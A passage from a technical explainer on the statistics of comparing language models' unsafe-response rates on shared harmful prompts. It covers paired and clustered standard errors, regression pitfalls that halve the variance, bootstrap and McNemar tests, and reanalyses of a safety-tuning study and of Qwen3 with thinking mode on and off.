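| 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | −50 points |
| 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
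| All 100 | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) | −15 points |

The pair-clustered standard error uses only the last column. The difference is −0.5 on 30 prompts and 0 on the other 70, so the average is −0.15. The squared deviations from that average sum to 30 × 0.35² + 70 × 0.15² = 5.25. Dividing by 100² gives a variance of 0.000525, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.023, or 2.3 points.

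The unpaired standard error uses each model's spread across prompts. The variance of the prompt-level rates is 0.16 for the base model and 0.1025 for the tuned model. Their sum divided by 100 is 0.002625, and the square root of that is 5.1 points. The pooled standard error uses only the overall rates and the 1,000 completions from each model. It is √(0.3 × 0.7/1,000 + 0.15 × 0.85/1,000), or 1.8 points.

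A regression with prompt fixed effects and clustering by unit gives a variance of 0.0002625, half the pair-clustered variance, and a standard error of 1.6 points. Software usually multiplies this variance by 1,999/1,899, because there are 2,000 completions and 101 coefficients, which raises the standard error to 1.7 points.

If only these 100 prompts matter, the uncertainty comes from the units where a model's answers were mixed. There are 30 of these, each with five unsafe completions out of ten, and each contributes 0.25/9 to the total. The divisor is 9 instead of 10 because the rate is estimated from the same ten completions. Dividing the total by 100² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.9 points. This figure is rough, since a model with a true unsafe rate of 5% on a prompt would give no unsafe answers in ten tries about 60% of the time.

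| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the difference (points) | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 5.1 | −25.0 to −5.0 | The models answered separate lists of prompts |
| Pair-clustered | 2.3 | −19.5 to −10.5 | The prompts are a sample and both models answered all of them |
| Pooled | 1.8 | −18.6 to −11.4 | Every completion answered a different prompt |
| Fixed effects, unit clusters | 1.6 | −18.2 to −11.8 | Only by coincidence |
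| The same, after software adjustment | 1.7 | −18.3 to −11.7 | Only by coincidence |
| These exact prompts only | 0.9 | −16.8 to −13.2 | No other prompts matter |

The unpaired variance is five times the pair-clustered variance. The evaluators would therefore need 500 prompts for each model, instead of 100 shared ones, to get a standard error of 2.3 points with separate lists. Matching by prompt helps this much here because the two models' rates are strongly correlated, at 0.82.

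Fixed effects with unit clusters would give a standard error of 1.6 points. That is too small if the evaluators care about prompts in general, because it is what they would expect from 200 prompts instead of 100, and too large if they care only about these exact prompts. Dropping the fixed effects but keeping the same clusters gives 5.1 points, the same as the unpaired formula.

All six intervals exclude zero, so the choice of method doesn't change the main conclusion here, but it could if the effect were smaller. With a difference of −4 points and the same standard errors, the pair-clustered interval would run from −8.5 to 0.5, while the adjusted interval with fixed effects and unit clusters would run from −7.3 to −0.7. The evaluators could report a significant improvement only if they used the second method.

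### How the bias depends on the number of completions

With K completions per unit, the software's degrees-of-freedom adjustment multiplies the halved variance by roughly 2K/(2K − 1). The reported variance divided by the correct one is then about

½ × 2K/(2K − 1) = K/(2K − 1)

The table applies this to the worked example, assuming that the true unsafe rates vary as the ten completions suggest. The completion noise, A, is estimated from the 30 mixed units to be 0.083. Subtracting the noise, A/10, from the observed variance of the differences, 0.0525, leaves about 0.044 for Var(p − q).

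| Completions per model per prompt (K) | Correct standard error (points) | Fixed effects, unit clusters, adjusted (points) | Ratio of variances | False positive rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.67 | 11.0% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.56 | 14.4% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.53 | 15.5% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.51 | 16.0% |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 16.5% |

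The false positive rates depend only on the ratio, so they apply to any evaluation with enough prompts. In the Moroccan simulations, de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar found a rate of 16.6% with 20 people per village, close to the 16.0% in the table.

This regression gives the right standard error when each model is sampled once per prompt. Much of the increase in false positives comes with the second completion, which brings the false positive rate to 11%. Going from one completion to ten lowers the regression's standard error from 3.6 points to 1.7, but the correct standard error falls only to 2.3. Sampling more than ten completions helps little, since even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 2.1 points. Doubling the number of prompts at K = 10 would reduce the standard error from 2.3 points to 1.6.

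With K = 1 and fixed effects, the adjustment also doubles the pair-clustered variance, which raises the standard error in the example from 3.6 points to about 5. At K = 10, it raises the standard error only from 2.3 to 2.4. Evaluators can avoid the problem by calculating the standard error directly from the P differences, without a regression.

The adjustment depends on the number of rows of data per unit, which isn't always K because some researchers average each model's completions on a prompt before running the regression. With averaging, the example has 200 rows instead of 2,000, one per unit, and the adjustment nearly doubles the variance. Fixed effects with unit clusters then give the correct figure of 2.3 points, compared with 1.7 from the same completions before averaging. De Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar make the same point about experiments in which researchers analyze village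 averages. A reader therefore needs to know what each row of the regression represented, as well as the clustering and the fixed effects, to tell whether a published safety comparison has the bias.

### When the pooled standard error is too small

The pooled standard error in the example, 1.8 points, is also below the correct 2.3, but for a different reason. It doesn't account for the similarity among one model's completions or the similarity between the two models, and K determines which omission has the larger effect.

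Write p̄ and q̄ for the two models' average unsafe rates. With many prompts, the pooled variance is close to

(1/PK) × [p̄(1 − p̄) + q̄(1 − q̄)]

The variance of a single completion from the base model, on a randomly chosen prompt, is p̄(1 − p̄). It splits into the average of p(1 − p), which is the randomness within prompts, and Var(p), which is the variation between them. The same holds for the tuned model, so the pooled variance equals

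(1/P) × [(Var(p) + Var(q))/K + A/K]

The correct variance, from earlier, is (1/P) × [Var(p − q) + A/K]. Both contain A/K, so the comparison comes down to the other terms. The pooled standard error is too small when

K > [Var(p) + Var(q)] / Var(p − q)

In the example, Var(p) + Var(q) is about 0.254 after removing the completion noise, and Var(p − q) is about 0.044, so the threshold is about 5.8 completions per prompt. With one completion per prompt, the pooled standard error would be 5.8 points, when the correct value is 3.6. With five completions it would be almost right, at 2.6 against 2.5, but with 100 it would be 0.6 against 2.1. The pooled standard error keeps falling toward zero as K grows, even though repeating the same 100 prompts can't remove the uncertainty that comes from sampling only 100 harmful prompts.

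If the two models' rates vary equally across prompts and have correlation r, then Var(p − q) is 2(1 − r) times the variance of either model's rate, and the threshold becomes 1/(1 − r).

| Correlation between the models' true rates (r) | The pooled standard error is too small when K is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.984 | 62 |

The last row uses the correlation that Chang and colleagues measured. For models as similar as theirs, a pooled standard error is too large in almost any realistic evaluation. Anthropic found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular tests, which would put the threshold between 1.4 and 3.3. Completion noise lowers the correlation between observed scores, so the true rates may be more strongly correlated and the thresholds somewhat higher.

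Successful safety tuning lowers the threshold. When one model's rates vary less than the other's, the threshold is below 1/(1 − r) for any positive r. If the tuned model refuses nearly everything, Var(q) is close to zero and Var(p − q) is close to Var(p), so the threshold is close to 1. The pooled standard error is then too small with as few as two completions per prompt, and the unpaired standard error is nearly right.

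Comparing a model with itself is a misleading way to check how often the pooled method gives false positives. When p and q are equal on every prompt, Var(p − q) is zero and the pooled standard error is too large for any K. For two runs of the base model in the example, it would be 2.0 points, about twice the correct 1.1, so false positives would be rare. The method can still produce many false positives when two models have the same average rate but fail on different prompts.

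A reader who knows the two unsafe rates, P and K can recalculate a pooled standard error, but needs the prompt-level results to tell whether it is too large or too small. By contrast, with prompt fixed effects, unit clusters and one row per completion, the standard error is biased downward whenever K is at least 2, because K/(2K − 1) is then below 1. This holds however closely the models' answers agree.

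## What evaluation guidance and software calculate

Evaluators who follow the usual statistical guidance for language models do not run that regression. Most of that guidance builds on Miller's 2024 paper, which recommends a simpler calculation when two models have answered the same questions. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, then calculates the standard error from those differences.

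### Subtracting before calculating

For each question i, let dᵢ be one model's score minus the other's. If the evaluators sampled several answers, each score is an average over them. With n questions and an average difference of d̄, the standard error is

√( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

In a safety comparison the questions are prompts, so n is P, and dᵢ and d̄ are the D and β of the previous section. The formula is then the same as the one for pair-level clustering, except that it divides by P(P − 1) instead of P². The difference matters only when there are few prompts. In the opening example, which had five prompts, the paired formula gives a standard error of 9.4 points and pair-level clustering gives 8.4.

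The paired formula therefore avoids the bias from the field experiments, because each prompt contributes only one number, the difference between the two models' scores. Miller derives clustered standard errors from a regression that has only a constant, with no separate intercept for each question. For two models, he applies this regression to the differences.

Readers of published results rarely have scores for every question. For them, Miller gives a version that needs only each model's standard error and the correlation r between the two models' question scores:

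√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

In the worked example with 100 prompts, the standard errors are 4.0 points for the base model and 3.2 for the tuned one, and the correlation r is 0.82. The formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the difference, the same as before. Miller encourages developers to publish these correlations, along with the paired differences and their standard errors, whenever they compare models.

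If the two standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction equal to the correlation r. Miller miscalculates this reduction in an example with two models whose question scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. He concludes that the variance falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives a reduction of half. Each model's variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so the paired variance is 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12.

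The slip carries over into his advice on the size of a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ at the 5% significance level, an evaluation needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [Var(p − q) + A/K] / δ²

questions, where the terms in square brackets are the two sources of variance from the previous section. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions if there is no randomness in the answers. With the corrected variance, it takes 727. In another of his examples, going from one answer per question to ten on a 198-question test lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8. The general lesson survives, which is that a test of one or two hundred questions can only detect fairly large differences. In the worked example, 100 prompts with ten completions each would reliably detect a true difference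 of about 6.4 points.

### Repeated answers and related questions

Miller recommends averaging the scores of the answers to each question and measuring the spread of those averages, instead of using a pooled standard error. A pooled standard error can be too large or too small for a difference between two models.

Collecting more answers to each question makes a model's overall score more precise, with diminishing returns. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question reduce the variance of the score by a third compared with one. Four answers reduce it by half and six by five ninths, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

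Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to avoid repeated sampling. In a true/false test where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, turning the randomness off makes every question a certain success or a certain failure. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it. It also changes the behavior being tested, so in a safety evaluation, a prompt that draws an unsafe answer one time in five could look perfectly safe.

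Some tests contain groups of related questions, and safety prompts often come in families too. Miller's paired formula for this case adds up the deviations within each group c before squaring:

(1/n) × √( Σ_c [ Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄) ]² )

If every group contains one question, this is exactly pair-level clustering. With larger groups, the correction can be substantial. Miller compared clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests:

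| Test | Related questions | Clustered standard error divided by unclustered |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 3.05 |
| MGSM | Translations of the same math question | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 1.10 |

These ratios apply to a single model's score. They can't be used to correct a difference between two models, because subtracting one score from the other removes part of the variation that questions in a group share. The formula is also unreliable with few groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested intervals made by resampling whole groups, a method closely related to clustered standard errors. With ten variants of each of ten math problems, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time.

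### How much pairing gains

Miller gave formulas and hypothetical examples for pairing, but little data on how much pairing helps. Wang measured this on more than 100,000 pairs of models, mostly in tests of coding, math and reasoning. He calls the uncertainty from the choice of questions "data noise" and the uncertainty from sampling answers "prediction noise". In the notation of the previous section, their variances are Var(p − q)/P and A/(PK), respectively.

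His example is two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. "Averaging" here means sampling enough answers per problem to remove most of the prediction noise.

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
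| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 | 2–4 |

Pairing alone roughly halves the variance of the difference between two models' scores. Wang found a similar gain on many tests, and suggests the rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference about equals the standard error of one model's score. The gain is much larger when pairing is combined with averaging, because pairing reduces only data noise and averaging reduces only prediction noise.

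Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same model, using 500 software engineering tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between them. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging over five consecutive saved versions of each model as well raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

The spread of the observed differences includes leftover prediction noise, which has to be subtracted to estimate the data noise, as in the previous section's table. This correction matters when there are few answers per question. When Wang skipped it in a test with five answers per question, his estimates of the data noise were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

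In most of Wang's comparisons, prediction noise was larger than data noise, so it was worth collecting extra answers. This may be less true of safety comparisons. All his data come from tests whose questions have correct answers, and models of similar ability tend to do badly on the same questions. Safety tuning may change a model's behavior a lot on some prompts and not at all on others, which would raise the data noise.

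### Small test sets

The usual 95% interval relies on the normal approximation, which Wang considers adequate for more than about 100 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue for more caution. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation in large samples.)

A simulation used 100 randomly drawn true success rates and generated 200 test results for each, with test sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For a single model and 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage was further below 95% for smaller tests. By comparison, calculating an interval from half the correct variance reduces coverage to about 83%, and adding more prompts doesn't correct this.

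The approximation fails completely when every result is the same. If a model gives no unsafe answers on 100 prompts, its estimated standard error is zero, which suggests that its true unsafe rate is known exactly. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single model, runs from 0% to 3.7% here.

They also simulated two models answering the same questions, usually with positively correlated results. The paired normal interval again fell short in small samples, and so did the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed questions many times. They propose a Bayesian method instead:

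1. Draw 10,000 combinations of two success rates and a correlation from a broad prior distribution.
2. Weight each combination by how well it predicts the four counts in the data: questions on which both models succeeded, only the first did, only the second did, or neither did.
3. Resample the combinations according to these weights, and take the middle 95% of the differences between the two rates.

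The Bayesian method takes one yes-or-no result per model per question, so evaluators with several completions per prompt would need to extend it. In further simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the paired normal interval was about as reliable as the Bayesian one when the two models were equally good, but less reliable when their performance differed greatly. The normal approximation may therefore do more harm to estimates of how much safer a model has become than to the false positive rate.

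In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) reports that a Bayesian paired method of this kind gets worse beyond about 125 questions. One likely reason is that fewer of the random draws in step 1 fit the data well as the number of questions grows. Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals for tests with fewer than 100 questions, and his evalstats package outputs no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 questions.

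### Comparing more than two models

Developers often compare one base model with several tuned versions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired analysis to this case. It treats each score as the sum of an effect of the language model, an effect of the question and leftover noise. With two language models, the method gives the same test as Miller's paired formula.

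Comparing more models creates more chances of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4.2%. This problem is separate from the halved variance, and each of the six tests was correct on its own.

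He then analyzed six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards. His first attempt included an effect for each subject but none for each question. This lost most of the benefit of using the same questions and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference between two models. Adding the question effect reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the paired formula.

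### What the software does by default

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Scoring Metrics* documentation page, Inspect averages repeated answers to each question before calculating most statistics. The `stderr()` function then calculates a standard error from the spread of those averages, which is correct for one model's unsafe rate. If a user turns the averaging off, `stderr()` treats every answer as a separate observation and gives a pooled standard error. A `cluster` option lets the user group observations by any label stored with the questions.

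UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* reference page lists no built-in metric for a paired difference. It suggests checking whether the confidence intervals for two models' accuracies overlap, which is a very demanding test when both models answered the same prompts. In the worked example, the two unsafe rates would have to differ by about 14 points before their intervals separated, whereas 4.5 points is enough for significance with the paired standard error. Inspect's defaults can therefore hide a real improvement, but they can't produce the halved variance, because Inspect analyzes each model separately. For a paired comparison, evaluators have to calculate the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt themselves.

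The Python package that Chandrahas (2026) describes in *evalci* subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question. Its `compare()` function can run a permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each question's difference. This is the same idea as the randomization test for small field experiments. The function also gives a bootstrap interval for the average difference. Both methods keep the two models' results on a question together, so neither halves the variance.

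The user still has to enter the data correctly. If they entered ten completions per prompt as ten separate questions, the package would treat the ten differences as independent, and the standard error in the worked example would be about 1.1 points instead of 2.3. Averaging the completions first avoids this. For repeated answers, Chandrahas also provides a function, `cluster_ci`, that resamples whole clusters.

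The basic commands in general regression software (`lm` in R, `regress` in Stata and `OLS` in Python's statsmodels) treat every row as independent unless the user specifies otherwise. In the worked example, with prompt fixed effects and one row per completion, this default gives a standard error of 1.0 point, and a test that used it would give false positives about 38% of the time. This error comes from ignoring clustering altogether, unlike the error from the halved variance, which gives false positives 16.5% of the time. A mixed model like the one Mandujano Reyes uses would have the same problem as the default if someone fitted it to individual completions without an effect for each combination of prompt and model.

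The table shows what each choice would give in the worked example.

| Calculation | Standard error (points) | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Miller's paired formula | 2.3 | None |
| Prompt fixed effects, clustered by prompt | 2.4 | Slightly too large after the software adjustment |
| Prompt fixed effects, clustered by each combination of prompt and model | 1.7 | Halved variance, after the software adjustment |
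| Prompt fixed effects, default standard errors | 1.0 | Ignores clustering |
| One difference per pair of completions, treated as independent | 1.1 | Ignores clustering |
| Inspect's default standard errors for the two models, combined | 5.1 | Ignores the shared prompts |
| The same with Inspect's averaging turned off | 1.8 | Pools the completions |

A user gets the halved variance only by including prompt fixed effects, keeping one row per completion, and clustering by each combination of prompt and model. None of the basic commands does this by default, but a user could easily choose this clustering because it groups the repeated completions they are trying to account for.

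Two-way clustering, by prompt and by model, can lead to the same result. This method adds the variance from clustering by prompt to the variance from clustering by model, then subtracts the variance from clustering by their combination. In this regression, each model's residuals sum to zero over all the prompts, so clustering by model contributes nothing. The subtracted term is half the correct variance, so only half remains. Packages then apply different small-sample adjustments, which can be large because there are only two models. A paper that describes its standard errors as "clustered by prompt and model" could mean either two-way clustering or clustering by the prompt-model combination.

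## A safety-tuned model compared with its base: the VibeThinker-3B study

Latif and colleagues tuned a small reasoning model for safety in three ways. They gave the same 200 harmful prompts to the original model and the three tuned versions, and sampled eight completions per model per prompt. They kept all the results for a prompt together when calculating their intervals, which avoids halving the variance. The details they published show that halving it would have changed the result of one of their three comparisons with the original model.

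The base model is VibeThinker-3B, which the Chinese internet company Sina Weibo released in June 2026. Xu, Liu and colleagues (*VibeThinker-3B*, 2026) built it by training a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, heavily on mathematics, programming and science problems. Latif and colleagues wanted it to refuse harmful requests more often without losing its skill at reasoning.

Two of their tuning methods use evolution strategies. At each step, they made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored each copy's answers to ten training prompts, and moved the model's weights toward the copies that scored well. They call the plain version ES. Their own method, ESPG, also steadily pulls the weights back toward their original values. The third method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples eight answers to each training prompt and reinforces those that score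 above the group's average. With all three methods, they put a safety instruction before every prompt during training but not during the test.

Half of the test prompts came from AILuminate and half from SORRY-Bench, two public collections of harmful requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 judged each complete response, including the visible reasoning, as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Unsafe completions out of 1,600 | Unsafe rate | Difference from base model (points) | Published 95% interval (points) |
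|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 247 | 15.44% | – | – |
| ES | 220 | 13.75% | −1.69 | −3.9 to 0.4 |
| ESPG | 159 | 9.94% | −5.50 | −7.6 to −3.5 |
| GRPO | 244 | 15.25% | −0.19 | −1.9 to 1.6 |

Only ESPG's interval excludes zero, but that alone doesn't show that ESPG works better than ES, so Latif and colleagues also compared the two directly. ESPG's unsafe rate was 3.81 points lower than ES's, with an interval for the difference from −6.13 to −1.63. This is the best-controlled comparison in the study because the two methods used the same 30 training prompts and differed only in the pull toward the original weights.

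### Resampling whole prompts

The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts:

1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the 200 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
2. For every prompt drawn, take all eight completions from all four models.
3. Recalculate the difference in unsafe rates between each tuned model and the base model.
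4. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval.

Latif and colleagues justify the second step by splitting the variance into the same two parts as Miller and Wang do, which makes the prompts the independent units. The models also tend to fail on the same prompts, and resampling preserves this covariance only if it keeps all the models' results on a prompt together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same approach for paraphrased questions and calls resampling whole questions the standard remedy for clustered data.

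With unlimited resamples, the variance of the resampled differences is exactly (1/P²) × Σ(D − β)², the formula for pair-level clustering. The choice of what to draw in a bootstrap corresponds to the choice of clusters in a regression:

| What the evaluator draws | Standard error that the bootstrap approximates |
|---|---|
| Prompts, each with both models' completions | Pair-clustered |
| Prompts, separately for each model | Unpaired |
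| Individual completions from each model's whole set | Pooled |
| Completions within each prompt and model, with the prompts fixed | These exact prompts only |

None of these four versions gives the halved variance, because a plain difference in rates involves no prompt fixed effects.

Bootstrap intervals of this kind are slightly too narrow. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), and that the percentile interval is narrower still because it behaves like an interval based on the normal distribution instead of the t-distribution. With 200 prompts, these two effects together narrow the interval by less than 1%. The resamples also vary in how many prompts come from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, although the test used exactly 100 from each. This also makes little difference. Combining the separate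 published intervals for the two collections gives ESPG a standard error of about 1.05 points, the same as the overall interval implies.

### What other methods would have given

Latif and colleagues did not report standard errors, so those in the next table are approximations from the published counts and intervals. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so ESPG's interval, which is 4.1 points wide, implies a paired standard error of about 1.05 points. The pooled figure can be calculated from the unsafe counts alone. With prompt fixed effects and unit-level clustering, the standard error is the paired one divided by √2, as de Chaisemartin and Ramirez-Cuellar showed for units of equal size. The usual software adjustment then multiplies it by 1.03.

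| Tuned model | Difference (points) | Paired | Pooled | Fixed effects, unit clusters | The same, after software adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES | −1.69 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| ESPG | −5.50 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| GRPO | −0.19 | 0.89 | 1.27 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

One published p-value lets us check this method. The difference for ES divided by its paired standard error is −1.54, which gives a p-value of 0.12 (the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction if the two models were equally safe). Latif and colleagues obtained 0.124 directly from the bootstrap.

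ESPG's improvement is significant by every method in the table, and GRPO's difference is close to zero by all of them. The result for ES depends on the method. Its published interval runs from −3.9 to 0.4, so it leaves open whether ES had any effect. With fixed effects and unit clusters, the interval would run from −3.2 to −0.2, with a p-value of 0.03. The software adjustment widens this interval only slightly, to between −3.3 and −0.1. A researcher who used fixed effects and unit clusters would have reported, from the same completions, that ES made the model significantly safer.

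Mistakenly halving the variance changes whether a difference is significant only when the inflated t-statistic lies between 1.96 and 2.77. The inflated statistic would be 2.2 for ES, 7.4 for ESPG and 0.3 for GRPO, so only the result for ES would change. Correcting for the three comparisons lowers the significance threshold to 0.0167, which would have kept ES from appearing significant, but only by luck, because the correction isn't designed to fix an understated variance.

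The size of the mistake also depends on how many models are in the regression. It would have been smaller if the researcher had put all four models into one regression, just as it was smaller in field experiments with larger groups. If the four models' results vary about equally around each prompt's average, unit-level clustering gives about three quarters of the correct variance instead of half. ES's standard error would then be about 0.95 points, and its interval would include zero.

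The pooled standard errors are too large here rather than too small, because with only eight completions per prompt, the similarity among one model's answers to a prompt has less effect than the similarity between the two models' answers. For GRPO, pooling gives an interval from −2.7 to 2.3, about 40% wider than the published one.

### How much matching by prompt gained

The pooled standard errors also suggest that the two models' true unsafe rates are strongly correlated. All three are too large with K = 8, and the threshold for K is at most 1/(1 − r), so the correlation r appears to be above 0.875 in each comparison. The evidence is weakest for ESPG, whose pooled and paired standard errors are fairly close.

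This agreement remained high after safety tuning, even though ESPG removed more than a third of the unsafe completions. The agreement would probably have been lower if any of the three methods had brought the unsafe rate close to zero.

Calculating the unpaired standard error exactly would require each model's spread across prompts, but the published figures are enough to give a lower bound. The randomness of the completions contributes to the paired variance, so it cannot be larger than that variance. The rest of the variation between individual completions must come from differences between prompts, which an unpaired analysis counts in full for both models. For ESPG, this puts the unpaired standard error at about 1.8 points or more, compared with 1.05 when paired. Matching by prompt therefore cut the variance to roughly a third or less of its unpaired value.

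The unpaired figure could be as high as 3.3 points if each model nearly always gave the same verdict on a given prompt. In that extreme case, ignoring the shared prompts would have made even ESPG's 5.5-point improvement inconclusive.

These recalculations rely on the normal approximation, so with only 200 prompts the intervals may be somewhat too narrow, as Bowyer and colleagues warn. The approximation doesn't affect the ratio between the paired and the unit-clustered standard errors.

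### McNemar's test for one completion per prompt

Latif and colleagues also ran a broader survey of released models, with one completion per prompt. When two models are compared, each prompt has four possible outcomes: both responses are safe, both are unsafe, only the first model's is unsafe, or only the second model's is unsafe. They analyzed these outcomes with McNemar's test, published in 1947.

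The test uses only the prompts on which the two models disagree. If the models are equally safe on average, a disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the first model is unsafe, and c the number on which only the second is. The exact two-sided p-value is the chance that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the data:

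p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, j) / 2^(b + c), summed over j from 0 to the smaller of b and c

Here C(b + c, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the disagreements. (If b equals c, the p-value is 1.)

The study also checked reasoning ability on 200 mathematics problems. The base model solved 186 and the GRPO version solved 176. They disagreed on 22 problems, of which 16 were solved only by the base model and 6 only by the GRPO version. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model, 6 or fewer would favor the GRPO version about 2.6% of the time, so the two-sided p-value is 0.052. A test that treats the two scores as independent gives 0.088.

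*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test to compare models with versions compressed to make them cheaper to run. In a typical case, the original and compressed models each answer about half the questions correctly and disagree on about 10% of them. Treating the two scores as independent then overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

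They also recommend removing questions on which the two versions will probably agree, because those add cost but don't help detect a change. A safety evaluator could likewise drop prompts that both models always refuse. But the difference in unsafe rates would then apply only to the remaining prompts and would look larger than on the full list.

McNemar's test is closely related to Miller's paired formula. With one completion per prompt, each difference D is −1, 0 or 1, and the standard error of their average is

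√( (b + c) − (b − c)²/n ) / n

where n is the number of prompts. The simpler version of McNemar's test divides b − c by √(b + c), which leaves out the second term because the expected difference is zero if the models are equally safe. Neither version can take eight completions per prompt as they stand.

### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

In one part of the survey, Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with its "thinking" mode on and off. For each size, the weights stayed the same and only the instruction to reason before answering changed. The comparison raises the same statistical problem as a test of safety tuning, though it isn't one, because each model answered the same prompts in both modes. They used up to 1,636 prompts from the two collections, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the final answers.

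| Model size (parameters) | Unsafe, thinking off | Unsafe, thinking on | Do the separate 95% intervals overlap? | Paired difference (points) | Paired 95% interval | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1% | 52.8% | No | 6.16 | 3.86 to 8.40 | below 0.001 |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7% | 40.8% | No | 9.24 | 7.08 to 11.39 | below 0.001 |
| 4 billion | 16.4% | 18.9% | Yes | 3.18 | 1.50 to 4.86 | below 0.001 |
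| 8 billion | 18.3% | 20.0% | Yes | 1.72 | 0.06 to 3.44 | 0.0535 |

The paired differences include only prompts with a recorded final answer in both modes, so they don't always equal the gap between the two rates.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, a reader who looked at the two rates separately would miss the difference between them. The confidence intervals calculated from the published counts are about 14.7% to 18.3% with thinking off and 17.1% to 20.9% with it on. Many readers would conclude from the overlap that there was no clear difference. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists this inference among common misreadings of confidence intervals, and *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to household health surveys, also warns against it.

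Three approaches to the same data set very different requirements for a significant difference:

| Approach | Approximate gap needed (points) |
|---|---|
| The separate intervals must not overlap | 3.7 |
| Unpaired test | 2.6 |
| Paired test | 1.7 |

The first row is too strict even for two unrelated lists of prompts, because it adds the two standard errors instead of their squares. The rest of the improvement comes from pairing, which lowers the standard error from about 1.34 points to 0.86. An evaluator with separate lists would need about 2.4 times as many prompts in each mode for the same precision. The simple gap between the two rates, 2.5 points, is just short of significant in the unpaired test but clearly significant in the paired one. The published interval implies that the two modes disagreed on only about 190 of the 1,604 shared prompts, with about 120 unsafe only when thinking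 was on and 70 only when it was off.

For the largest model, the bootstrap interval lies just above zero, but the exact p-value from McNemar's test is slightly above 0.05. The published difference and p-value imply that 112 prompts got unsafe answers only with thinking on and 84 only with it off. With these counts, the simpler version of the test gives a statistic of (112 − 84)/√(112 + 84) = 2 and a p-value of 0.046.

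*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) explains this kind of discrepancy. The exact test guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%, but because the number of disagreements is a whole number, the rate usually can't be exactly 5% and ends up well below it. Across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, the exact test's false positive rate averaged 2.0%. The simpler version's rate averaged 4.3% and never exceeded 5.4%.

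Fagerland and colleagues recommend either the simpler version or a compromise called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. The mid-p test's false-positive rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. For the largest Qwen3 model, it also gives a p-value of about 0.046. For the mathematics scores of the GRPO version, it lowers the p-value from 0.052 to 0.035.

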